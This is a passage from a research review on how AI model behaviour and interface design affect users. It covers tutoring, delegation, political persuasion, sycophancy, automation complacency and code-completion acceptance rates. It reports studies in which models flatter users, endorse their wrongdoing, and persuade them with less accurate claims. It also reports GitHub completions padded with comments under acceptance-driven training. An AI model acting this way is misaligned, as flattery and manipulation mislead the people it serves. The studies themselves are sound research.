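| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences, not percentage points. For example, if the control group had scored 40 out of 100 during practice, the GPT Base group would have scored 59 and the GPT Tutor group 91. If the control group had scored 60 on the exam, the GPT Base group would have scored about 50.

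Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" while practising and so did worse on their own. GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm. Students who used it scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, but no better in the exam, which they took without AI.

The trial is strong evidence that the same model can damage learning or leave it unharmed, depending on how a developer sets it up. It is weaker evidence about interfaces, because GPT Tutor had different prompts from GPT Base, including hints written by teachers. These prompts changed how the model was told to behave and also gave it information that GPT Base lacked about the problems.

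Behaviour and interface are hard to distinguish here, even in principle. An instruction to give hints instead of answers is part of the model's configuration, but it also changes what a student must do to get an answer, which is part of the interface. To separate them, researchers could give one group GPT Base with its instructions unchanged, but require students to enter an attempt before the chat opens. A second group could have GPT Tutor's instructions and hints without having to make an attempt first. If only the second group scored as well as the control group on the exam, researchers could attribute that result to the instructions and hints.

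### When people are told to use the assistant

Differences between users can also limit how much a design changes behaviour. In *Delegating or Doing*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 undergraduates 16 small tasks on a website for managing posts and user accounts, such as creating a post or deleting a user. One group had only the site's ordinary pages and forms. A second group also had a chat assistant, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, that could do the tasks on request. The researchers gave a third group the same pages and assistant but told them to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

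Telling people to rely on the assistant raised their use of it only modestly, according to Dizon and colleagues, who do not report the averages. Some people who got this instruction used the assistant for many jobs, and others rarely or never used it. Across both groups with an assistant, stable differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how many messages they sent, and controlling for the instruction did not change this share.

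Dizon and colleagues conclude that designers should not make delegation the default, because if an explicit instruction can't produce uniform use, a default won't either. That doesn't follow, since the experiment did not test a default. The students still had to open the chat and describe each job, whereas under a default the assistant would have started the job unless they stopped it. A default can also shift the average a long way without making everyone behave alike, as opt-out organ donation does.

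The number of messages may also understate the instruction's effect. People who received the instruction made 5.7 clicks per job, compared with 8.1 for those who had the assistant but no instruction and 10.0 for those with no assistant. One message can replace several clicks, so a small increase in messages could mean a larger increase in delegated work. The time people took did not differ significantly between the groups.

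Dizon and colleagues expected people to be more cautious about delegating actions that are hard to undo. But participants sent about as many messages per job for deletions (0.39) as for looking something up (0.39), and the differences between types of job were not significant. Participants may have worded deletion requests more carefully or checked the results, which a message count would not show. The posts and users also belonged to an experiment, so nothing real was at stake. Still, these data do not support the expectation that users will hold back from risky requests, and the researchers recommend building confirmations, previews and an undo option into the assistant.

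### What the comparisons isolate

Of these experiments, the one on AI plans comes closest to isolating an interface step, because everyone reviewed the same drafts. However, this control removed much of what people do with a generative tool, such as asking for a different answer. A method that psychologists call yoking could keep some of the control while still allowing free use. One student would use the chat freely, and a second student would receive the same advice, split up and attached to the relevant sentences. If the second student caught more of the mistakes in the advice, the presentation would be responsible, regardless of what the first student had asked for.

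The Turkish trial compared complete packages, so it does not identify which part made the difference. Anyone choosing between similar packages, such as a school, may not need to know that and can still use the result. But the result would mislead a developer who copied GPT Tutor's screen without its teachers' hints.

The small samples matter most where researchers found no difference or had no comparison group. The 22 students who used AnchoredAI were enough to establish a large drop in the size of pastes, but the studies of 16 volunteers with a new editor and four with similarity bars mainly suggest what to test next. Novelty could also make designs that require more attention look more effective than they are. A student might read every margin comment during an eight-minute task but accept them all unread by the end of term, and even a week with a new editor may be too short to reveal that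 change.

Short tasks also leave out later outcomes, such as the exam in the Turkish study. GPT Base led to better practice scores than the textbook, and only the exam revealed the harm. The AnchoredAI experiment ended with the revised essays, so it can't show whether the extra mental effort would make students better at editing their next essay or only tire them.

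## Experiments that change the model and keep the interface

Experiments on political persuasion separate the model's effects from the interface's more cleanly than the Turkish tutoring trial did, because everyone uses the same chat window and the researchers change only the model or its instructions.

### Bigger models, retrained models and different instructions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The model's effect was the difference between these participants' final opinions and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

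Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model before post-training. Across all the models, ten times as much compute added 1.59 points of persuasion. But companies post-train their models in different and mostly secret ways, which could hide an effect of scale or look like one. The researchers therefore gave identical post-training to a set of open models, from very small to very large. Among these, ten times the compute added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had post-trained, it added 0.32 points, which could easily be chance.

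The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. According to the researchers' fitted line, a hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.19 points.

This comparison is less controlled than it appears, because only OpenAI knows what it changed. Post-training can improve a model's factual recall or reasoning as well as change how it argues, so two models of equal scale may differ in capability.

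The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4o to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.32 points for open models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. It raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The small model itself had not changed, but a much larger model was now choosing among its replies, so this isn't purely a change in behaviour either.

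The simplest way to change the model is to change its instructions. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the participant added an average of 0.43 points and never more than one point, although many people fear this would make AI propaganda much more powerful.

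More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The newer GPT-4o made more checkable claims than the older version, but the share that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The false claims don't seem to have made it more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

### A conversation compared with a message

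Hackenburg and colleagues also compared two interfaces by having some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions by 2.94 points more than its message did, an increase of 41%. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%.

These figures can't be ranked against the others by percentage alone, because a percentage increase depends on its starting point. A gain of three points is a 50% increase for a model that began at 6, and a 30% increase for one that began at 10. According to the paper's abstract, post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. That is close to the figure for conversation, but the two gains may differ in points.

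Measuring in points avoids that problem, but it doesn't settle how large a change to compare. Replacing a message with a conversation added 2.94 points, which is more than the 1.59 for a tenfold increase in compute but less than the 4.77 that a thousandfold increase would add if the line continued that far. There is no clear reason to treat either comparison as the fair one, and no standard way to equate the switch to conversation with several months of post-training at OpenAI. The figures show what each change achieved in these experiments, but not whether design matters more or less than the model.

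Conversation also changed more than the presentation. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, far longer than it takes to read 200 words, and the model could make more claims and answer objections. A yoked design would help here too, with some participants reading a transcript of another person's conversation so that they see just as many arguments but can't reply.

A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained. The co-writing experiments have no comparable follow-up. Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political argument with a chatbot.

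### Newer models in the same chat window

The models in those experiments date from May 2025 or earlier. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four models from the second half of 2025 on 6,157 people. Each model argued against the participant's view on either raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour or making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition.

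The table shows how many percentage points each model changed the share of people who supported the policy, compared with a placebo group. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half used an instruction to rely on information. The outcome is yes-or-no, so these points are not comparable with those of Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Model | Overall | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
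|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The overall figures have standard errors of three to five points because effects varied with the policy and the side the model took. The ranking is more certain for the minimum wage alone, where Claude shifted support by 16.7 points and Grok by 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4. An earlier version of Claude also ranked first in an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 people.

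Changing GPT-5's instruction made a difference of more than nine points, compared with a gap of about seven between the most and least persuasive models. GPT-4.1 had also become less persuasive with the information instruction in August, so GPT-5's drop is probably not a fluke. Yet the same kind of instruction helped Claude and Grok, and it was the best of the eight that Hackenburg and colleagues tried. The effect of an instruction apparently depends on the model, so a developer can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will work the same way on another.

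The two papers also differ on why models persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with changes of opinion, while urging people to act, for instance by signing a petition, had a strong one. Neither team randomly assigned how many claims a model made or how often it urged action, and a model may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already changing their mind.

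Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their experiments don't isolate capability, since the four companies train their models differently. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four, although it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Chen and colleagues also cite a comparison with campaign advertising. The August models beat a campaign video on immigration by 20.3 points to 13.5, whereas an earlier study with an older model found no clear difference between AI and campaign advertising. But the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words in reply to what the participant said.

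### Models that take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies how sycophantic models affect people's judgment of their own conduct. It first measures how common sycophancy is in eleven leading models. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

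In the most realistic of the paper's three experiments, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with one of two models. One model endorsed their actions about as often as commercial products do, and the other disapproved. People who used the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher.

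The other experiments asked 1,605 people to imagine themselves in a dilemma from Reddit and read a single reply. Endorsement had a larger effect here, shifting judgments by 1.5 to 2 points. The effect did not change with the reply's tone, which was either warm and chatty or neutral, or with whether the reply was labelled as coming from a person or an AI, although people trusted the supposed human more. The label is part of the interface, so this interface change had no measurable effect on people's judgment, while changing the model's behaviour had a large one.

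Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The one-point gap is therefore the difference between the effects of approving and disapproving replies, and some of it may come from the critical model making people doubt themselves. In the live experiment, nobody had established who was right in the original conflict, so some of the people who felt more justified may have been correct. This is less of a problem for the imagined dilemmas, which Reddit readers had already judged.

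Endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This omission is hard for users to notice, as are the gaps in a writing assistant's suggestions. Participants often described the sycophantic model as objective or fair.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested slant and flattery together in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, where voters put candidates in order of preference. An AI search tool returned information either for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the information had a strong effect on people's attitudes, and the flattering tone had a smaller effect of its own. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by either. The stronger effect of slant fits with the results on personal conflicts, where it mattered what the model approved of and not how warmly it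 wrote.

### What people learn from a biased algorithm, and from an accurate one

An assistant might also change the judgments people make before they see its answer. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using algorithms much simpler than today's assistants. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers labeled sets "sad" 65% of the time.

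The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the faces do little to predict the answers, a program is right more often if it guesses the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the program on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", after which it labeled every set sad.

Next, a new group judged 300 sets of faces. They gave their own answer to each, then saw the program's and could change theirs. The share of their first answers that were "sad" rose from 49.9% beforehand to 61% by the last block of trials. It did not rise this way when the answers shown came from other people instead.

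Participants committed to an answer on each set before they saw the program's, so the program's answer could not anchor them on that set. But what they had learned from its earlier answers still affected their judgment. Designs that make people answer first could have the same problem.

A second experiment showed that the same process can improve judgment. In it, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, working with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one gave estimates about 25 points too high on average, and one made errors of the same average size but in no consistent direction. After working with the biased algorithm, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high, up from 0.6 at the start. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The inconsistent algorithm did not make them biased, so people were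 picking up the direction of the biased algorithm's errors.

Glickman and Sharot measured as much influence on people from the biased algorithm as from the accurate one, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

Labels mattered in this research, unlike in the sycophancy experiments. When people disagreed with the program about the faces, they switched to its answer 33% of the time if they knew it was an AI and 17% of the time if they thought it was another person. Perhaps people expected a computer to be good at averaging faces but had no such expectation about judging a quarrel between friends.

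The tasks with faces and dots are unlike everyday use of AI, but Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. It drew White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, people more often picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager.

### Whether better AI makes people check less

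If an assistant is nearly always right, people rarely find errors when they check its work, and they may stop checking. A more accurate assistant could therefore lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua set out this argument as a mathematical model and tested it on recruiters.

In the model, a machine gives each job candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. If p is the share of candidates who are suitable and a is the machine's precision, the probability that a candidate with a given score is suitable is:

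P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can accept the machine's verdict or check the candidate at a cost C, which reveals the right answer with certainty. Checking is worthwhile only if P lies between C and 1 − C, where the machine's verdict leaves enough doubt.

Suppose that half the candidates are suitable, checking costs 0.1, and a candidate scores 0.8. With a precision of 2, P is 0.80, so the recruiter checks and gets the answer right. With a precision of 3, P rises to 0.94, so the recruiter hires without checking and is wrong about 6% of such candidates. If the precision kept rising, these mistakes would eventually disappear. Under the model, accuracy should therefore first fall and then recover as the machine improves.

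Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each on mathematical ability. The applications came from people whose real test scores were known. Some recruiters worked without AI, and the others had an AI that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it before judging the 32 applications that counted.

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. They also did better on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often their decisions were correct.

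Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. Recruiters with the stronger AI therefore did better than those with none, although Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* says they did worse. Collins also points out that they would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the stronger AI. They fell more than ten points short of that, so they must have overruled it on at least one application in ten. They may have put in less effort, but on these figures they would have done better to follow the AI more often.

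The model assumes that a person who checks always finds the right answer, and these recruiters fell far short of that. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the assumption is a simplification and argues that the tension would remain without it. The comparison also has a problem, because the instructions said the stronger AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that any real effect came from these words rather than the percentages, and doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate.

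In a different model of checking, from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), better AI never makes the results worse. A worker checks until the remaining chance of an error is too small to justify more time. As the AI improves, the worker reaches that point sooner, but the final error rate stays the same. Once the AI's own error rate falls below that level, the worker stops checking, and any further improvement in the AI means fewer errors. An interface can also reduce the errors that get through by making checks quicker, for instance by showing a source next to each claim.

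That model assumes a worker who judges the risks correctly and stays alert. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that people are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as an AI becomes more accurate. The number of errors also depends on the amount of work. If AI halves a review agency's error rate but triples the number of applications it receives, harmful approvals rise by half.

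*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested how people use a model's answers to questions that are hard for the model. Seeing the answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. A more accurate model should therefore improve people's overall accuracy, unless they use its answers differently because it is right more often.

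In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI in a chat window. The researchers had the AI argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. They used the fifth to test whether participants still followed its advice.

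When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the rates were 48% for the AI that had always been wrong and 38% for the one that had always been right. Another experiment in the paper varied feedback and accuracy together and found the same pattern.

In these experiments, people relied heavily on the assistant from the start and stopped only when they saw it fail. Whether they see it fail depends partly on the interface. A coding tool that runs tests can expose a mistake within seconds, while a chatbot giving career advice may never do so. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study knew how accurate their AI was and had practised with feedback, which may be why they adjusted their effort. Many users of ordinary chatbots don't know how accurate the AI is and haven't had that practice.

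Interviews about AI agents suggest that success does matter over longer periods. Interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) saw less point in checking an agent that kept getting things right, and also checked less when they were rushed or the stakes were low. One began checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist, which they said "snapped me out of it". Five short conversations in an experiment may be too few for this kind of complacency to develop.

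### Capability and configured behaviour

The best evidence on capability comes from the open models with identical post-training, where larger models argued more persuasively. But in every persuasion experiment, an instruction told the model which side to argue for. A developer could reverse the side by editing one line, without making the model less capable. Greater capability can therefore make an assistant more influential, but it doesn't determine the direction of that influence. Flattery and slanted search results also depend on how the assistant is configured. Eleven leading models readily endorsed their users, which suggests that greater capability has not eliminated flattery.

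Accuracy is harder to classify. Jones and colleagues made their AI unreliable by telling a competent model to defend wrong answers, and Glickman and Sharot programmed their dot-counting algorithms to be wrong. A weak model's unintended mistakes may be clumsier and easier for users to catch. Dell'Acqua came closer to testing capability by comparing two imperfect algorithms that software engineers had built for the same task, one of which predicted better. The better algorithm clearly reduced the time people spent checking, but its effect on how often they were right was too small to measure.

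## Acceptance rates for code and text completion

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment each made 44 decisions. A programmer with an AI assistant can make that many in a couple of hours by accepting or ignoring suggestions, and the software logs every one. The Tab feature of Cursor, an AI code editor, handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Unlike most of the experiments, these logs record real work. Companies often summarise them as an acceptance rate, but that figure depends heavily on what the software counts and which suggestions it displays.

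### What the editor records

When a programmer types the first line of a function and pauses, the editor sends the surrounding code to a model. If the model's suggestion arrives before the programmer moves on, it appears in grey at the cursor. The programmer can press Tab to insert it, then keep, edit or delete it like any other code.

GitHub logs these steps for Copilot, its coding assistant. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, published averages for 2,047 developers over four weeks in early 2022:

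| Event | Average per developer |
|---|---|
| Moments when a suggestion might have been appropriate | 13,085 |
| Suggestions shown | 1,872 |
| Suggestions accepted | 504 |
| Accepted and unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 |
| Accepted and unchanged after ten minutes | 241 |
| Accepted and less than a third altered after ten minutes | 382 |

The acceptance rate is 504 divided by 1,872, or 27%. One could also use the same log to calculate a rate of 4%, for acceptances per possible moment, or 13%, for suggestions that stayed unchanged for ten minutes.

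In editors made by the software company JetBrains, programmers see only 31% of the suggestions the model generates and accept 31% of those they see, according to de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*. This means that about one in ten generated suggestions is accepted.

Counting Tab presses also misses some of what people do with suggestions. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built Clover, a completion tool that runs on Google's Gemini 3 and offers one line at a time. In their study, 55 students in a university programming course used it for an exercise of up to an hour. At least once, 34 of the students typed out a suggestion character by character instead of pressing Tab, which would be counted as a refusal in a log that tracks only Tab.

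Clover also counts a suggestion as rejected if the student edits or deletes it straight after pressing Tab. On average, students accepted 17.1 suggestions with Tab and left them alone, edited 17.7 immediately, deleted 0.6, typed out 1.3 and ignored 36.3. Clover's definition gives an overall acceptance rate of about 25%, while counting every press of Tab gives about 48%. (A few heavy users pull these averages up, so neither figure describes a typical student.)

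### Published rates

*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of acceptance that accounts for later edits. The service suggests code in Ansible, a language for automating the set-up of computers. Users accepted 65.9% of its suggestions, but then deleted 18% of the accepted ones and rewrote at least half of another 7%. The paper's "strong acceptance rate" counts a suggestion only if the user keeps it, edits less than half of it and doesn't change the module name, which determines what the code does. By this measure the rate was 49.1%.

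Two employers have published detailed figures for Copilot. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 400 developers at Zoominfo, which sells business contact data. *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development* (Ng, Fauzi and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 70 developers who build software for Singapore's government. The table also includes comparison figures that Sahoo and colleagues collected for Google's and Meta's internal tools.

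| Tool and period | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, early 2022 | Suggestions | 27% |
| Google's internal tool, cited in 2024 | Single-line suggestions | 25% |
| Google's internal tool, cited in 2024 | Multi-line suggestions | 34% |
| Meta's CodeCompose, cited in 2024 | Suggestions | 22% |
| Ansible Lightspeed, April 2023 to May 2024 | Suggestions, at first | 65.9% |
| Ansible Lightspeed, April 2023 to May 2024 | Suggestions, strong acceptance | 49.1% |
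| Copilot in Singapore, October 2023 to January 2024 | Suggestions | 22% |
| Copilot at ZoomInfo, November to December 2024 | Suggestions | 33% |
| Copilot at ZoomInfo, November to December 2024 | Lines of code | 20% |
| JetBrains cloud completion, reported in 2026 | Suggestions | 31% |

Lightspeed's acceptance rate doesn't show that it has the best model. Its users describe a step in plain English and press Enter, so they have in effect asked for the code. Copilot instead predicts what someone wants when they pause. Sahoo and colleagues also left out the 63% of users who tried Lightspeed on one day and never came back.

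At ZoomInfo, the acceptance rate for lines is lower than the rate for suggestions partly because accepting any part of a suggestion counts as accepting all of it, and developers may also prefer short suggestions. The company averages its developers' individual rates, so someone who saw ten suggestions counts as much as someone who saw a thousand. In the 2022 Copilot data, averaging this way gives 26% instead of 27%, and the median developer accepted 24%.

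Acceptance rates for the same product can also vary widely between workplaces. Developers in the Singapore trial accepted less than 5% of Copilot's suggestions for Java, while those at ZoomInfo accepted about 30%. The Singapore figure is based on only 49 acceptances, and Copilot may have improved in the year between the two measurements, but the kind of Java the developers were writing probably mattered too.

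Copilot users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Ziegler and colleagues found that this was mostly because people who usually programmed at weekends accepted a higher share of suggestions. People accepted a lower share when they worked outside their usual hours.

Text tools are even harder to compare. A phone keyboard can record an acceptance for completing "ca" to "call", which saves two letters, while an email program may offer the rest of a sentence. In the 2023 co-writing experiment, writers accepted one word at a time and could take half a suggestion, so the AI's share of the finished text was a more useful figure than the acceptance rate. JetBrains tracks a similar figure for code, the "ratio of completed code", which is the number of characters that completion inserted divided by all the characters written.

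### Acceptance and productivity

Companies adopted the acceptance rate partly because of the 2022 Copilot study. Ziegler and colleagues surveyed users of a free preview, asking how much they agreed with 12 statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". They averaged each person's answers into a productivity score and compared it with that person's log.

Of the measures the researchers tried, acceptance rate correlated most strongly with the score, at 0.24. They had expected persistence to correlate more strongly, since a suggestion that is accepted and then deleted wastes the user's time twice. But the share of accepted suggestions unchanged after 30 seconds had a correlation of only 0.06, and the share unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of zero. The researchers' explanation is that a rough suggestion can be a useful template, and may help more than a perfect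 but obvious line that only saves typing.

The contrast is less sharp when persistence is measured as a share of all suggestions shown. Its correlation with the score is then 0.23 for suggestions mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, and 0.17 for those wholly unchanged after ten minutes. People apparently felt more productive when Copilot often gave them something they wanted, and whether they edited it later mattered less to them.

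A correlation of 0.24 means acceptance rates account for about 6% of the variation in how productive people said they were. The correlation doesn't show that accepting suggestions made anyone more productive, because people who like a tool may both accept more from it and rate it more highly, and people with routine work may get better suggestions and finish sooner anyway. Only about one in eight of the people GitHub emailed gave an answer that the researchers could match to a log.

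Developers can also misjudge their own productivity. De Moor and colleagues cite an experiment with early-2025 tools in which experienced developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may well have gone, but the gap between perceived and actual speed is a reason not to test a measure only against what users say.

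Some reports nevertheless treat acceptance as a benefit in itself. GitHub's *Research* (2024) studied Copilot at the consulting firm Accenture and, in its analysis of company-wide adoption, defined success as accepting a suggestion. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) found that Copilot users' acceptance rates rose over six months and took this as a sign of growing productivity. Users may have learned to get better suggestions, but they may also have started checking them less, or the least satisfied users may have stopped using Copilot and so no longer counted in the figures. Researchers still have no agreed measure of productivity with these tools, according to *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026).

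### Raising the rate by showing fewer suggestions

Suppose an assistant shows 1,000 suggestions and programmers accept 300 of them, a rate of 30%. The company then adds a filter that hides the 400 weakest, of which programmers would have accepted 20. They now accept 280 of 600, or 47%. The model is the same, and programmers get slightly less from it, but the acceptance rate has risen by more than half.

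JetBrains ran close to this experiment on real users. De Moor and colleagues trained a small program to predict from typing speed, the surrounding code and other signals whether someone would accept a suggestion, and to hide it if not. Some users got this filter and others did not, in three tests with between 157 and 278 people each:

| Programming language | Acceptance rate | Ratio of completed code |
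|---|---|---|
| Java | 47% higher | 10% lower |
| Python | 33% higher | 14% lower |
| Kotlin | 48% higher | 14% lower |

These are relative changes, so a 47% increase would raise a 30% rate to 44%. The ratio of completed code fell all three times, though each fall could be due to chance. A larger test, with about 3,500 people, tried a program that decides whether to request a suggestion. Acceptance rose by 2.7%, while the ratio of completed code fell by a statistically significant 2.4%.

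The filter changed when suggestions reached the user but left the model unchanged. This interface change alone had a large effect on the acceptance rate. A company whose rate rose by half because it showed fewer suggestions might easily credit a better model instead.

Hiding suggestions can still be a good idea. Every unwanted suggestion interrupts someone, and in the Java test, users pressed Escape, clicked or moved the cursor to dismiss 37% fewer of the suggestions they saw. A company has to decide how many useful suggestions it should give up to spare people the useless ones.

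Cursor answers it with a reward, a score that its training process teaches the model to maximise. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues describe, the model gets 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and nothing if it stays silent. If p is the probability that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

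The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it, which means that one accepted suggestion makes up for three unwanted ones. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of Copilot's software, which found that it skipped suggestions scoring below 15%. That score was probably a similar estimate of the chance of acceptance.

Cursor released a model trained in this way in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If users worked as before, the number of suggestions they accepted hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Hiding 21% of the old model's suggestions, if users would have rejected all of those hidden, would have raised the acceptance rate by 27%. The new model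 may also write better suggestions, but perfect filtering alone could account for almost all of the increase. Cursor trained the model itself to withhold suggestions, so a decision about the interface has become part of the model's configured behaviour.

*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) reports that acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2% after a filter began blocking 35% of requests. Removing suggestions that users would have rejected can't explain the whole increase. Even if they would have rejected every blocked suggestion, the rate would have reached only 28%. The figures come from nine active developers before and after the change, so the developers may have got used to the tool or moved on to easier work. They may also have paid more attention to the remaining suggestions because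 they were interrupted less often.

Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2022 that splitting suggestions up can also inflate the acceptance rate. If an assistant cuts every suggestion in half and offers the second half only to people who accept the first, 30 acceptances out of 100 become 60 out of 130. The rate rises from 30% to 46%, although users receive the same amount of code.

GitHub later acknowledged a version of this problem in Copilot. According to *The road to better completions*, the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also tracks how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. A newer model increased that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. But an early attempt to train it produced long completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary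 commentary.

*The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (Nettur, Karpurapu et al., 2025) describes similar evidence from a study of 535 programmers, in which using acceptance to decide which suggestions to show could lead to worse suggestions. One alternative is to judge quality with an automatic grader, which GitHub uses to help train its next-edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code. This avoids rewarding a suggestion just because someone pressed Tab, as long as the grader can recognise good code.

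### Whether accepting means judging

Suppose two programmers each see 100 suggestions, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The first accepts 30 right ones and no wrong ones. The second accepts 18 right ones and 12 wrong ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 30%, but the second accepts right and wrong suggestions at the same rate, as if choosing at random. Researchers can't use a log to distinguish the two programmers unless it also records which suggestions were wrong.

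Hutchison and colleagues had Clover occasionally suggest a misleading line, such as one that counts down when the student needs to count up, without telling students beforehand. Students who accepted more suggestions with Tab also accepted more of the misleading ones, with a correlation of 0.73.

Part of that correlation is built in, because the misleading lines count towards both figures and anyone who accepts most suggestions will accept most of the bad ones too. Still, the correlation shows that the students with high acceptance rates were not simply the ones who had received better suggestions. Measuring judgment would require comparing how often each student accepted good lines and bad ones, as signal detection theory does with hits and false alarms.

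Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to accept fewer misleading lines, but the correlation of −0.26 could be due to chance in a group of 55. Accepting misleading lines was only weakly related to how many tests a student's finished program passed (−0.17). Students could run their code as often as they liked, so some probably checked bad lines after accepting them, by seeing a test fail and fixing the code.

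Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to check it, or reject one without assessing it. Sahoo and colleagues think some Lightspeed users found several lines of grey text hard to read, so they pressed Tab, read the code properly and then deleted it. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) treats any rejection within 0.3 seconds as a blind dismissal, because nobody could have assessed the code in that time.

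A low acceptance rate can also hide influence. If someone reads a suggested function, dismisses it and writes their own version with the same structure, the suggestion still counts as a rejection. Essay writers who accepted none of the AI's words may have been influenced in the same way.

### Errors in the code people keep

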